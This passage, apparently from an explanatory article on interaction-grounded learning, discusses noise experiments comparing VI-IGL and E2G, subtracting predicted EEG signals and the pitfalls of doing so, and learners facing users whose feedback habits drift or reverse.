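| What the noise depends on, besides the reward | VI-IGL, 10% noise | E2G, 10% noise | VI-IGL, 30% noise | E2G, 30% noise |
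|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0% | 25.0% | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| The guess | 73.6% | 21.6% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| The true label | 72.1% | 15.4% | 51.4% | 24.6% |
| Both | 65.2% | 20.6% | 50.3% | 18.5% |

VI-IGL is clearly better than E2G in every row but, as with the letters, the comparison shows more about training than about the two objectives. With 10% noise, a decoder that only checks for a 1 still works well. If the best available policy classifies 90% of digits correctly, it reaches a J of about 0.72. The noise can add at most 0.1 to the J of any other policy, so the policy with the highest J must be right at least about 78% of the time. E2G's accuracy is only 15% to 25%, so its training failed to find that policy.

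The value of the second term is also less clear than the paper suggests. It helped most when there was no noise, raising accuracy from 55.7% to 81.6%. At 30% noise, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in three of the four rows. The best β varied with the kind of noise, and a deployed learner would have no accuracy figures to choose it by. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 24 points in the noisy tests.

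### Subtracting the action and the context

Researchers who record brain signals often try to remove unwanted dependence before any learning starts. They fit a model that predicts the signal from the experimental conditions, such as which number was on the screen, then subtract the prediction and analyse what remains, the *residuals*. In 2021 Xie and colleagues suggested that this practice could make full conditional independence approximately true for EEG.

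In IGL, subtracting the predicted signal can also remove the effect of the reward. The reward depends on the context and the action, so a model that predicts the signal from both will also predict the reward's average effect. If the model has a separate term for every combination of context and action, the average residual is zero for each combination, and a learner that compares these averages cannot recover the reward.

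A model that uses only the action is less harmful, but it can still mislead. Suppose a patient welcomes water 80% of the time at any hour, and welcomes a blanket 10% of the time on hot afternoons and 30% of the time at night. The signal is the reward plus an effect of the item.

| Offer | Average reward | Average residual, hot afternoon | Average residual, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
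| Blanket | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Subtracting the average for each item removes the information that the patient prefers water. At night the device would therefore choose the blanket, which she wants 30% of the time, over water, which she wants 80% of the time.

The designer could avoid this by measuring the effect of the action separately. In the number-guessing task, for example, the person could first watch numbers without judging them, and the researchers could subtract the brain's response to each number from later recordings. This requires no labels, but it assumes that seeing a 7 has the same effect on the brain whether or not the person is judging it, and that the effects of seeing and judging add together.

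Subtraction also removes only differences in averages. If one item makes the signal more variable or strengthens the response to the reward, the residuals still depend on the item. In EEG, each moment's signal resembles the last, so the reaction to one offer can carry over into the recording of the next.

In 2021, Xie and colleagues hoped to develop a way to clean the signal for IGL. Their 2022 method instead learned a separate decoder for each action, which makes the subtraction unnecessary.

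### Users who change

Drift was one of the original reasons for IGL, but the 2021 theorem assumes a stationary environment. The 2026 work of Zhang and colleagues also assumes a fixed context distribution and a fixed reward function.

The 2026 theorem allows feedback to differ between contexts, so a designer might add the date to the context. But because dates don't recur, the learner would have to interpret each day's gestures with a decoder trained only on gestures from earlier days, and no theorem described here guarantees that this works.

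A practical learner could use only recent rounds and keep making some random offers. Suppose the probabilities of the patient's gestures change by at most v per round, the learner explores in a fraction ε of rounds, and it uses the last W rounds. Ignoring constants, its loss per round is about

ε + 1/√(εW) + vW.

The three terms are the loss from exploring, the error from limited data and the error from outdated data. They are roughly equal when ε is about v^(1/4). If the patient's habits change completely over a million rounds, v is one millionth and each term is about 0.03. Unlike in the stationary case, the loss per round never shrinks to zero, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

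The learner also has to keep checking the sign. Suppose the patient at first raises her hand after 90% of welcome offers and 20% of unwelcome ones, and her habits slowly reverse until the rates are 20% and 90%. Halfway through, she raises it after 55% of both, so the learner can't tell from her gestures which offers were welcome. If it keeps using its old decoder past that point, it will have the wrong sign, even though the change was gradual. It can recover only by comparing its decoded rewards with the baseline again.

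The learner's own progress can cause such a reversal. If a device starts out making mostly bad offers, the patient may come to expect them, so a good offer surprises her. Once the device has learned to make mostly good offers, she expects those, and a bad offer surprises her. A device that still treated surprise as a sign of success would begin to make bad offers again.

People may also adapt on purpose, a case the 2021 theory leaves open. In neurofeedback, where people watch a display of their own brain activity and try to change that activity, the human usually does the adapting.

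One side can correct a wrong sign by adapting to the other. If the patient notices that tapping her fingers brings more of whatever she tapped at, she can start tapping for the things she likes, which makes the device's reversed decoder correct. But if she and the device both reverse their conventions at the same time, the sign will still be wrong.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) comes closer to these conditions than experiments on fixed datasets do. It found that implicit feedback from real people over a long deployment was effective for training a model, without anyone labelling the data. The study used a narrow task to keep costs down, so its models specialised in that task.

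In any such deployment, the success rate can rise because the model has improved, because users have learned how to deal with it, or both. Operators can separate the two causes by keeping an unchanged copy of the first model in service for some conversations. If that copy's success rate also rises, the users have adapted.
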